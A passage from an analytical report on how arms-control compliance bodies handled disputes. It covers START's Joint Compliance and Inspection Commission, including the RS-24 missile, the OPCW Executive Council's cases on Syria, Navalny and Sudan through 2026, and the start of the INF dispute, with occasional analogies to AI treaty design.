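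After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took its place in the treaty. START was in force from December 1994 until 5 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010).

### More definitions and more evidence

The negotiators tried to remove doubts that had occupied the earlier commission for years. An annex, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines more than 120 terms, including "airplane" and "each year". The SALT I negotiators had failed to agree on what a heavy missile was. START set the threshold at a launch weight of 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight of 4,350 kilograms, both taken from the SS-19. (Throw-weight is roughly the load a missile can deliver, including its warheads and the device that releases them.) START also forbade each side to "produce" certain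 weapons, where SALT II had used "develop". The U.S. government's analysis of the treaty, published by FAS, explains that production is easier to check and that the two governments had disagreed about what "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty.

START turned some old complaints into rules. It banned the conversion of launch-control silos into missile silos, which American analysts had worried about in 1975. It also put the burden of proof on the owners of new bombers. Any new bomber with an area above 310 square metres, seen from overhead, counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner satisfied the other side that it was not one.

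Satellites remained important, but the parties no longer had to rely on them alone. Under the articles in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, and reported changes. Missiles under test radio back measurements of their performance, known as telemetry, and the 1984 compliance report had accused the Soviets of coding these signals. START required both sides to broadcast them uncoded and hand over recordings after each flight, with exceptions for up to 11 tests a year. The treaty also provided for nine kinds of inspection, and American monitors stayed at the gates of the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built its mobile missiles, to check what came out.

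The parties now had far better evidence than the commissioners of the 1970s, but also many more procedures to argue about.

### What the commission could do

Article XV established the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), in which the parties would:

- resolve questions about compliance;
- agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness";
- resolve questions about how the treaty applied to new kinds of strategic weapon.

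In the Standing Consultative Commission, the parties had promised only to "consider" compliance questions. Under START they promised to "resolve" them, but this gave the new commission no more power, because it also worked only by agreement.

Much of the commission's practical value came from its second task. Every party had to ratify an amendment to START, which in the United States required the Senate's approval. But the parties could change the treaty's detailed protocols through the commission if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Much of this business was mundane. In the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the American delegation thanked Russia for its response to a complaint about inspectors flying in aircraft not equipped for passengers. According to the Acronym Institute (1997), a batch of documents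 from June 1997 mostly concerned the size of the sites open to inspection. By October 2009 the parties had reached Agreement 56, whose text appears in Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009).

The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* set deadlines for meetings. Either side could call a session, the other had 14 days to reply, and they had to meet within 30 days of the date first proposed. The American analysis, in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, says the drafters had learned from earlier commissions. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the Soviets had resisted holding a session on a single subject, so START's commission had to meet however short the agenda was.

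A government with an urgent concern could call a special session. The other side had to reply within seven days, and the session could last no more than 30 days, so that neither side could stall. The accuser could also propose a visit to the suspected site, but the visit required the owner's consent, which made it much weaker than a mandatory inspection.

The commission's discussions were confidential, but documents recording its results were public unless the parties agreed otherwise. The publication rule partly answered Senator Muskie's 1979 complaint about secrecy, but it did not cover disputes that produced no document.

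Agreement among five parties could have become very slow. Once the United States and at least one other party had signed a text, the rest had 30 days to accept it or object. Silence normally counted as consent. A party that objected had to attend the next session unless the parties had resolved its objection by then.

### When a modified missile became a new one

START let the parties modernise their missiles but banned them from increasing the number of warheads attributed to an existing type. A state might have evaded that ban by making a small change to a single-warhead missile, calling it new and declaring that it carried six. The drafters therefore required a "new type" to differ from every previously declared type in at least one of the ways listed below.

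The table also applies the test to two Russian missiles. Topol, which the United States calls the SS-25, is a mobile missile with one warhead, and Topol-M, or SS-27, is its successor. The figures come from *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), an article on the website of Podvig's research project on Russian nuclear forces.

| Feature | Change needed for a new type | Topol | Mobile Topol-M | Difference |
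|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | 3 | 3 | None |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any | Solid | Solid | None |
| Launch weight | 10% or more | 45.1 tonnes | 47.2 tonnes | +4.7% |
| Length without front section | 10% or more | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% |
| Length of first stage | 10% or more | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% |
| Diameter of first stage | 5% or more | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% |
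| Throw-weight | Increase of 21% or more, with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length | 1,000 kg | About 1,200 kg | About +20% |

According to the American analysis that FAS published, the test was meant to ensure that a party made a "significant effort", including engineering work and flight tests, before it could claim a new type. It would also help the other side tell missiles apart and count them. A new missile could differ from each earlier type in a different way, for example by having more stages than one and a wider first stage than another.

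Topol-M fell about one percentage point short of the throw-weight threshold and met none of the others, so it counted as a variant of Topol and could carry only one warhead. *Is RS-24 a new missile* argues that Topol-M was really a different missile, and that the definition was written to let it pass as a variant.

Moscow's interests had changed since the 1980s. Under SALT II, Soviet officials had insisted that the Topol missile (the SS-X-25 in the 1984 compliance report) was not a new type. START allowed new types but froze the number of warheads on old ones, which gave Russia a reason to call a modified missile new. Similarly, a rule on when a modified AI model counts as new would create incentives that depend on what the label allows a developer to do.

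### The RS-24

On 29 May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile it declared to be a new type. It was essentially a Topol-M with a new front section for several warheads. Podvig and Woolf explain that Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were reaching the end of their service lives and that Topol-M was the only ICBM it was producing. Putting more warheads on Topol-M was the only practical way to maintain the number of warheads on its land-based missiles. The flight tests appeared to involve three warheads, according to *Second test launch of RS-24 ICBM* (2007).

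The thresholds for a new type were exact, but whether the RS-24 met them depended on which missile it was compared with, much as the reference point had decided the result in the dispute over nuclear test yields. The RS-24's first stage was apparently the same as Topol-M's, and so 6.8% shorter than Topol's. Compared with Topol, it needed a throw-weight of only 1,210 kilograms to qualify as a new type, less than 1% more than Topol-M already had. It could not qualify at any throw-weight if compared with Topol-M, because the first stage had not changed.

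Russia had a reasonable textual argument for using Topol as the baseline. A new type had to differ from each "type" already declared, and Topol-M was officially only a variant of Topol. The United States had called it a variant in an earlier commission statement, published by the U.S. Department of Defense. The purpose of the test weighed against this choice, since the RS-24 hardly differed from the missile that Votkinsk was already building.

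Russia could also put off part of the question. START let a state treat a new type of missile as a "prototype", with no declared throw-weight or number of warheads, as long as the state had flown no more than 20 and deployed none. The state could therefore develop the missile before it counted towards the treaty's limits. In December 2007 the commander of Russia's missile forces expected deployment to take about three years, by which time START would have expired.

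At the commission's 31st session, in late 2007, the Americans asked how the RS-24 differed enough from Topol-M to be a new type. They also asked how monitors would tell the two missiles' launch canisters apart. A launch canister is the tube in which a mobile missile travels and from which it is fired. The statements of 5 December, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007), dealt with identification:

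- Russia would mark the one converted test launcher with paint "or in a similar manner" and send the United States a photograph.
- An RS-24 canister leaving Votkinsk would have a removable section at the front, painted red, and a four-digit number on its left side.
- The United States accepted that its existing checks at the factory gate were sufficient.

START required canisters of different types to be distinguishable by function as well as appearance, and the American analysis had added that the differences must be "meaningful". The red section was a weak example of such a difference. A secret U.S. State Department cable, *JCIC-XXXIV-GUIDANCE-001* (2009), reports that it served only to help transport the canister in existing railcars. At the test range, a longer section replaced it.

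### A political choice in technical form

The two governments had agreed on how to recognise an RS-24 but not, at least in the published statements, on why it was new. Podvig and Woolf believe that both governments knew the missile could be considered a violation and that the United States made a political decision not to pursue it. *Is RS-24 a new missile* found American restraint unsurprising because the George W. Bush administration did not intend to extend START. Washington also had no new compliance report in which to make the charge publicly. The Washington Times (2010) noted that in July 2010 the latest one still dated from 2005.

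An explicit exception for the RS-24 would have been more candid, but it would have changed a substantive obligation and so probably required an amendment ratified by all five parties. Markings and launcher conversions were clearly within the commission's powers, which made them a convenient basis for a settlement.

In the leaked cable with instructions for the June 2009 session, the U.S. State Department still expressed "concerns" about the missile and complained that Russia had not explained why Topol should be the baseline. This suggests that Podvig and Woolf oversimplify when they write that the matter never became a compliance concern. Russian flight-test data showed that the RS-24 and Topol-M accelerated in very similar ways. Monitors at Votkinsk had also recorded nine differences between the Topol-M canisters leaving the factory and Russia's official photographs of them, so the photographs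 were a poor guide for telling the missiles apart. The Americans kept asking questions, but their instructions in the cable did not include alleging a breach.

The settlement helped preserve the treaty. Inspections and data exchanges continued for two more years, and a formal accusation would probably not have made Russia abandon a missile it thought it needed. But the settlement weakened the new-type test, which was supposed to make a state build a substantially different missile before adding warheads. Russia was adding them to a missile it already had. Podvig and Woolf argue that this could count as militarily significant, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not have deployed otherwise.

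The harm was smaller because START's overall limits would still have applied to the RS-24 once Russia deployed it, and because the treaty had only two years left. With ten years left, either side could have cited the RS-24 as a precedent for adding warheads to other missiles, which would have greatly weakened the ban.

### Warhead covers and other disputes

START allowed inspectors to look at the front of a deployed missile and confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. Russia covered the warhead to protect secret design details, but a large cover might also hide extra warheads.

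For Topol, the parties found a solution that did not require Russia to uncover anything. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated its cover at a missile base and let American inspectors measure it. The cover was 229 centimetres long, with a rigid ring at each end. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out the procedure that followed. At each inspection, the Americans would measure the cover twice and compare the average with the 2006 figures, allowing a difference of 5%. The Russian escorts would thread a wire cable through the rear ring so that nobody could take it apart, and tie a cord around one of its spokes. The inspectors would put their own seals on the cable and the cord, look at the covered missile for 15 minutes, and then check that the seals were intact.

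If everything matched, the inspectors would record that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads. The first inspection under the new procedure would serve as a trial, and the arrangement would formally take effect 30 days later unless the United States had raised a problem with it that remained unresolved.

The parties did not find a similar solution for Topol-M. The United States had complained since 2003 that the missile's soft cover enclosed far more space than one warhead needed and that inspectors could not measure the cover or see where it was attached. Russia replied that it was balancing inspection against secrecy, and in July 2008 it said it was looking for an acceptable solution. In April 2009 American inspectors still could not confirm that a Topol-M carried only one warhead. The doubt mattered because Russia had based the RS-24 on the Topol-M.

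The United States and Russia partly settled a dispute over the destruction of old Topol missiles. A missile counted towards the limits until its owner had eliminated it, and for 109 Topols Russia had not presented the guidance section of the device that releases the warhead. From January 2008 Russia followed a new procedure that included this component. By May 2009 the United States had agreed to remove 54 missiles from the count, but it would remove each of the 109 only after Russia had destroyed its missing guidance section.

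In a dispute over measuring launch canisters, the parties set the legal question aside. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the United States said at the commission's 24th session that it would measure each specified kind of canister on a mobile launcher once a year, "without prejudice" to its legal position. But the 2005 compliance report listed Russia's refusal to allow canister measurements among the long-standing issues.

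Russia also complained about a plant in Courtland, where the United States was using first-stage motors from old Trident I submarine missiles to build targets for missile-defence tests. The United States called the plant a production facility under START and the targets space launch vehicles. Russia objected that a target was not a Trident I, that the treaty had no category for it, and that inspectors would not know how to classify it. Russia argued that a missile's type depended on its appearance, dimensions and technical characteristics, though it would have had trouble defending the RS-24 by that standard. In May 2009, Washington told its delegation to repeat its earlier arguments about Courtland.

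### What remained open in 2009

The American compliance report of July 2010 found that Russia had kept within START's central limits for the treaty's 15-year term. It also said that several issues raised by each side in the commission remained unresolved when the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010). Russia published its own complaints about American compliance on 7 August. The finding on the central limits is strong evidence that START worked, because the United States had unusually good access and reason to look for breaches.

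Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, told senators that the parties had resolved most of the compliance issues satisfactorily. She said most of the issues came from different interpretations of START's complex inspection rules. The Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance* (2010) mentions that the parties had settled earlier disputes over the movement of mobile missiles and the inspection of warheads.

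The public report did not describe the open issues. Gottemoeller said they were minor and technical and that the two sides had agreed to keep them confidential, according to The Moscow Times' *US Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*. The May 2009 cable suggests they may have included the Topol-M covers, the RS-24 and Courtland, though the parties could have settled some of these in the final months. If the covers were among them, "minor" understated the problem, because inspectors had been unable to verify the warhead count of Russia's newest deployed ICBM.

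Gottemoeller also said that the remaining issues "went away when START went out of force", as the Arms Control Association (2010) reported. The inspections ended too, and the last American inspector had to leave Russia by midnight on 4 December 2009. Almost a year later, Gottemoeller (2010) wrote in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* that the United States had since received no data on Russia's strategic forces and inspected none of its bases, while New START awaited a vote in the Senate.

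## 1997–2026: the OPCW Executive Council

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and almost every country has joined it. Its 41-member Executive Council can outvote the state under suspicion, whereas the START commission could decide nothing without Russia's consent. Any party to the convention can demand an inspection on another party's territory at short notice.

### A ban defined by purpose, and lists with quantities

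The nuclear treaties limited objects that a satellite or an inspector could count. That approach does not suit chemicals, because factories and hospitals use many that can also kill. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) states that a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Ralf Trapp advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years.

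A waterworks can legally hold tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if soldiers load it into a bomb. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot measure intention. The second half of the test matters because they can measure type and quantity. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

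For routine inspections the convention uses a second kind of rule, three lists of chemicals called schedules, with quantities attached.

| List | Examples | What the quantity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical or protective research |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent; ingredients of nerve agents | Plants must declare their work above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
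| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
| On no list | Chlorine | No declaration, but the ban on weapons still applies |

The lists determine what governments declare and where inspectors go, but they do not limit the ban. A state could stay within every quantity in the table and still break the convention, and the other members would then have to argue about the state's purpose.

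### Who decides

The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff in The Hague, carries out inspections and reports the facts. The Executive Council oversees compliance from day to day and can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, has final authority. If a state ignores the Council's request, the Conference can suspend some of its rights. The Executive Council and the Conference can each refer a grave case to the UN Security Council.

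The OPCW's member states elect the Council by region, with Western Europe and other Western states holding ten seats, the most of any group. The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, so 14 members can block a decision by abstaining or voting against it. The Conference must first seek consensus. If that fails, it can vote after a pause, and then needs only two thirds of those voting for or against.

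The negotiators never fully agreed on whether the Council could declare a state in breach. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), by a participant in the final stage of the negotiations, reports that some developing countries wanted an international body to decide, while the United States wanted each government to judge for itself. They compromised by instructing the Council to "address any concerns" about whether a breach had occurred. The U.S. State Department told the Senate in 1993 that these words did not let the Council decide whether a state was in breach. Trapp infers from the voting rules that it can. That is a fair reading, although the Council could also use its votes only to request action.

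### From a question to an inspection

*Article IX* of the convention sets out what a suspicious government can do. It can begin with questions, in five steps:

1. It can ask the other state directly. The other state must reply within 10 days and explain how its information resolves the doubt.
2. It can ask through the Council, which must forward the question within 24 hours. The other state again has 10 days, and the Council must pass on the reply within another 24 hours.
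3. If it finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may call on the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, to appoint experts to examine the available evidence.
4. If it is still not satisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.
5. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, or is urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference.

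Like the Standing Consultative Commission, this procedure covers situations that are merely "ambiguous". A government under suspicion can also ask the Council to help clear its name. The main advance on the American-Soviet arrangement is that states must answer by a deadline. But the asking state alone judges whether an answer is adequate, and the article sets no penalty for a poor one.

A state can also skip the questions and request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The requesting state sends the request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General must notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team reaches the border.

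The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part. If both have seats, nine of the other 39 members can keep the inspection going by not voting against it. Inaction therefore helps the accuser, whereas it helps the accused in the Council's ordinary decisions.

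The inspected state can protect itself by delaying access to the site for up to 120 hours after notification, shielding secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and offering other ways to prove its compliance. The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that abused it may have to pay some of the cost. At least one draft AI treaty borrows from this article.

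### Why no state has used the challenge inspection

The negotiators spent much of their time on challenge inspections, but no state had requested one by 2019, when Trapp wrote, and the Council's reports from 2025 and early 2026 record no requests. The Secretariat still prepares for them, and according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the Director-General reported on its readiness that July.

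Trapp thinks that in the Syrian case governments feared both the political risk and the damage a badly executed first inspection would do to the procedure itself. The article's terms suggest other reasons. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose intelligence sources. The inspected state has up to five days to clean a room or move a few drums, and if the inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks reckless and the accused can claim innocence. Long disuse has probably made governments more reluctant, because the first request would now be an extraordinary accusation.

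Governments also had easier options than requesting a challenge inspection. They could ask questions privately, invite the Secretariat to help with their own investigations, or support a mission that the suspected state had accepted. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure this effect.

### Settling small disputes by consensus

For about 15 years the Council rarely used its power to vote. The commission that prepared for the convention had left more than 60 questions open, and the members wanted answers that everyone would apply. Russia, Iran and Pakistan were also not among the first members, and Trapp suggests that early votes might have complicated their decision to join.

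One of the longest arguments was over which mixtures plants had to declare. The convention exempted mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, but it gave no figure. Governments chose their own, so a plant might have to declare a product in one country while a competitor making the same product elsewhere did not. In 2000 the Conference set the limit at 30% for Schedule 3 and for the less dangerous part of Schedule 2. Governments did not agree on the more toxic part until 2009. Under the 2009 agreement, plants no longer had to declare mixtures containing 1% or less, and those containing 1 to 10% were exempt only if the plant handled small amounts in a year.

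For 12 years, members applied a numerical rule without an agreed number. This did little harm because the number only determined which plants had to file declarations, and the ban on weapons applied to all of them. A similar gap would have mattered much more in a rule that limited the most dangerous activity itself.

In another case, two obligations conflicted. Austria found a small number of old chemical weapons but had no plant to destroy them, and Germany had one. The convention required the weapons' destruction but also banned any transfer of chemical weapons. In March 2007 the Council approved the shipment to Germany, subject to conditions. It did not need to decide which rule ranked higher, because everyone agreed on the result.

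The OPCW was just as lenient with states that were late with their declarations or national laws. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the members' initial declarations were missing. The United States was late in declaring its chemical industry because it had not passed the necessary law. Officials called these lapses implementation deficiencies and offered legal and technical help. In 2003 the members gave themselves two years to put their national laws in order, but ten years later 97 of them had still not finished.

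Trapp credits this approach with building lasting commitment to the convention. It was also slow. The Council put off decisions that lacked consensus, and Trapp quotes one observer who described a "culture of deferral."

### The missed destruction deadlines

States with chemical weapons had to destroy them by 29 April 2007, and the Conference could extend the deadline by at most five years. Albania missed the 2007 deadline by a few months, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It told the Council two days beforehand and never asked for an extension.

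The larger stockpiles were a more serious problem. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that by the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed 60% of the roughly 40,000 tons it had declared, and the United States 90% of its roughly 28,000 tons. In Libya, a breakdown, UN sanctions and civil war had interrupted destruction. All three countries were going to miss the final deadline of 29 April 2012, and the United States had warned in 2006 that it expected to.

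Nobody disputed the date or the tonnage, so the members only had to decide what to call the failure and what to do about it. They could have amended the convention, but Trapp argues that a later deadline would have made the breach look normal. They briefly considered invoking the article on sanctions but dropped the idea as counterproductive.

After more than a year of negotiation, the Conference adopted a third solution on 1 December 2011, by 101 votes to one. The three states would continue destroying their weapons under inspection, at their own expense. Each had to submit a detailed plan with a completion date and report regularly on its progress. The Council would meet immediately after the deadline and later send delegations to the destruction sites, and the Conference would review the situation. The Conference did not declare any state in breach in the decision, which uses the word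 "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble.

Iran cast the only vote against the decision. It wanted the Conference to recognise the non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a tight time limit and hold a special conference. Iran had the stronger legal argument, since the deadline was clear and the convention allowed no further extension. But a formal finding would not have sped up the construction of destruction plants, and it might have made Russia and the United States less willing to accept extra scrutiny.

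The results favour the arrangement. Russia had planned to finish destroying its stockpile in December 2015 but finished in September 2017. The United States had planned to finish in September 2023 and did so that July. The arrangement worked because the late states admitted the delay and wanted to complete the job, and because inspectors could watch the stockpiles shrink. Libya received the same terms, which suggests that powerful states were not simply excusing themselves, although war gave Libya a better reason for delay.

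The Council can remain this patient almost indefinitely. Japan also missed its April 2012 deadline for destroying the chemical weapons its army had abandoned in China, and the Council endorsed a plan the two countries had worked out together. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the work was still going on in March 2026, and the Council again urged Japan to finish "as early as possible".

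### Syria from 2013 to 2017

Syria joined the convention under the threat of American military action, after an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, in the Ghouta district near Damascus in August 2013. On 27 September the Council adopted a version of a plan that Russia and the United States had agreed on to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the UN Security Council made it binding. Within about a year, a joint UN-OPCW mission had removed Syria's declared stockpile.

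By 2014 there were new reports of attacks with toxic chemicals, and OPCW members doubted that Syria had declared everything. The 2013 decision had given them a stronger tool than the challenge inspection. Any member could name a site as part of the Syrian programme, and the Secretariat had to inspect it unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection. By 2019 no member had used this right either.

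Instead, the Director-General set up two missions with Syria's consent. The Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in what Syria had declared, and the Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether chemicals had been used in attacks. This got inspectors into the country quickly. But member states had never negotiated the missions' terms or agreed on a standard of proof, and the missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. After the Fact-Finding Mission reported on a chlorine attack in Douma in April 2018, both governments criticized its choice of witnesses and laboratories and said it had not followed the convention's procedures. Trapp sees this vulnerability as a consequence of avoiding the formal procedures. Syria and Russia would probably have contested an unwelcome finding anyway, but the improvised rules gave them more to object to.

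The Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible for an attack, so in 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to do so. It attributed several attacks to the Syrian armed forces, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. That November the Executive Council considered two opposing drafts about a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. One, from Iran and Russia, questioned the investigation. The other, from the United States, Colombia, Estonia and Saudi Arabia, held Syria responsible. The Council could not agree on either. The United States was now asking the Council to judge Syria's compliance, although during the treaty negotiations it had argued that each government should judge compliance for itself.

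### Attribution, the 2020 decision and the suspension

Britain and its allies then took the matter to the Conference. At a special session in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which gathers evidence but does not act as a court.

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group that has documented the war.

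On 9 July 2020 the Council acted on the report. It reasoned that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, its 2013 declaration and the destruction that followed could not have covered its whole programme. This inference was useful because it turned a dispute about who had dropped a bomb into a concrete demand for missing information. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions connected with the attacks, disclose any remaining chemical weapons, and correct its original declaration. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, one more than needed, while three voted against and nine abstained.

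Syria met none of the demands. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. Oman Observer reported 87 votes in favour and 15 against, including those of Russia, China and Iran, with 34 abstentions. If abstentions had counted, as they do in the Council, the votes in favour would have fallen just short of two thirds. Newsday reported that this was the first time the OPCW had imposed this penalty on a member.

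The suspension was mild. Syria remained a member, could still attend meetings and submit documents, and had the same obligations as before. The suspension did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad's government to cooperate.

### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in, and from March 2025 its teams visited declared and suspected sites, took samples, interviewed former experts and collected documents that nobody outside the old programme had seen. They found munitions, equipment and facilities that Assad's government had never declared. On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include some of them. That November the Director-General told the Conference that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy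 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

These discoveries are the best available check on the 2020 decision. The majority had correctly concluded from indirect evidence that Syria was hiding weapons.

The members then had to decide when to restore Syria's rights. The 2021 decision required them to wait until the Director-General confirmed that Syria had met every demand. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. But in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had already let the Council restore the rights without the Director-General's confirmation, "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent.

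The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar drafted the decision, and 66 other members sponsored it. The Council also approved arrangements that day for verifying the storage and destruction of weapons at two Syrian sites. Like the American handling of the RS-24 missile, the decision was a political choice to accept less than the rule required. But the members changed the condition openly and left the remaining obligations in place. Their claim that the decision sets no precedent is less convincing, since the next suspended state will surely cite it.

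### Did voting break the Council?

Russia, China and their supporters argued that the 2018 vote had in effect amended the convention by majority and had given the organisation work that belonged to the UN Security Council. Later that year China and Russia proposed a decision on preserving the OPCW's "integrity", which the Conference rejected by 82 votes to 30. Members even had to vote on the budget, because it included money for the attribution team. The 2018 review conference ended without an agreed final document. Trapp, who supports the OPCW's right to investigate, worried that decisions increasingly followed political allegiance.

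Defenders of voting can point to the treaty's two-thirds rule, which the drafters included so that a single member could not block prompt decisions on suspected breaches. If the Council had kept to consensus, Russia or Iran could have blocked any finding on Syria, including one that later turned out to be correct.

The order of events also suggests that the votes were mainly a symptom of the Council's loss of unity. Trapp dates that loss to the years when the Joint Investigative Mechanism began to blame Syrian forces. The Council had deadlocked over Khan Shaykhun seven months before the 2018 vote. Russia had troops in Syria by then and was unlikely to accept a finding against its ally under any voting rule.

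The Council could also still reach consensus after holding votes. In October 2025 it approved the rapid destruction of any chemical weapons left in Syria. China and Iran "dissociated themselves from the consensus" (OPCW, *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council*, 2025) but did not force a vote. This let them record an objection without delaying the work, which is not possible in a two-party commission.

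The stronger criticism is that the votes achieved little while Assad was in power. They established an official position, kept pressing Syria for missing information and denied it a say in the organisation, but they did not get inspectors into the hidden sites, which became accessible only when the government changed.

### Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine

Cases involving Russia itself have tested the Article IX procedure more directly. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, treated the attack as a crime and asked the Secretariat to confirm the identity of the poison. It also demanded an explanation from Russia, but Trapp notes that Britain did not follow the steps in Article IX. British officials hinted at an undeclared Russian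 weapons programme but never formally raised it as a compliance case. In 2019 the members added several Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia and was soon in a Berlin hospital. At Germany's request the OPCW took samples, and its laboratories found a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself listed. The convention's purpose-based ban still covered the agent, because poisoning a person is not a permitted purpose. If the convention had banned only the chemicals on its schedules, a small change to the molecule might have put it outside the rules.

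Russia denied responsibility and complained that Germany would not share its evidence. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions under the first step of Article IX, which gave it ten days to reply. Russia answered in time, largely with questions of its own, and the 45 were not satisfied. None of them requested a challenge inspection. A request would have had to name a place to inspect, and more than a year after the poisoning there was probably no useful place to name.

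The war in Ukraine has raised a different problem of purpose. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using toxic chemicals. Between November 2024 and June 2025 the OPCW reported three times that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a tear gas. The convention allows police to use CS for riot control but prohibits its use as a method of warfare. Its presence in a trench suggested a forbidden use, but the OPCW's reports did not identify the user. The 2018 decision allows the Director-General to help a member identify the perpetrators of an attack if the member asks.

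Russia failed to win re-election to the Council in 2023, so it attended the sessions of 2025 and early 2026 as an observer, while Ukraine had a seat. The reports of those sessions record repeated exchanges between the two delegations but no Council decision on who had used chemicals in the war.

### Requests through the Council in 2025 and 2026

Some governments have recently used the second step of Article IX. In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before. In June, Mauritania, Chad and Benin each asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan. The chairperson forwarded the requests in a note dated 17 June. Sudan replied within the ten days allowed, and the Council had passed on the reply by 23 June.

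The procedure then slowed. In July the Council "noted" both the requests and the reply and kept the matter on its agenda. It did the same in October, and delegations were still discussing the case in March 2026. The published reports contain no judgement on whether Sudan's answer was adequate. Sudan had a seat on the Council throughout, but none of the three states that had questioned it did.

On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used the same step to question Russia. The chairperson forwarded the request the same day, which gave Russia until 15 March to reply. The Council debated the request at its session that closed on 13 March, two days before the reply was due. It heard a Russian statement and decided to keep the matter under review. The Council did not name the subject of the request in its published report.

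## 2013–2026: disputes the INF and New START commissions did not settle

The United States and Russia lost the last two treaties limiting their nuclear missiles during the same period that the OPCW's members argued over Syria. Each treaty had a consultative commission that, like START's, could act only when its members agreed. The INF Treaty's commission held two formal meetings about Russia's 9M729 missile before the treaty ended in 2019. Russia refused to meet in the New START commission from late 2022, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

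### The 9M729 and the rule on test launchers

The INF Treaty's ban on missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty also let each side test these missiles from land, at any range, if the launcher was fixed, used only for tests, and looked different from an operational one. But if a country fired the same missile from a truck, the treaty banned every missile of that type.

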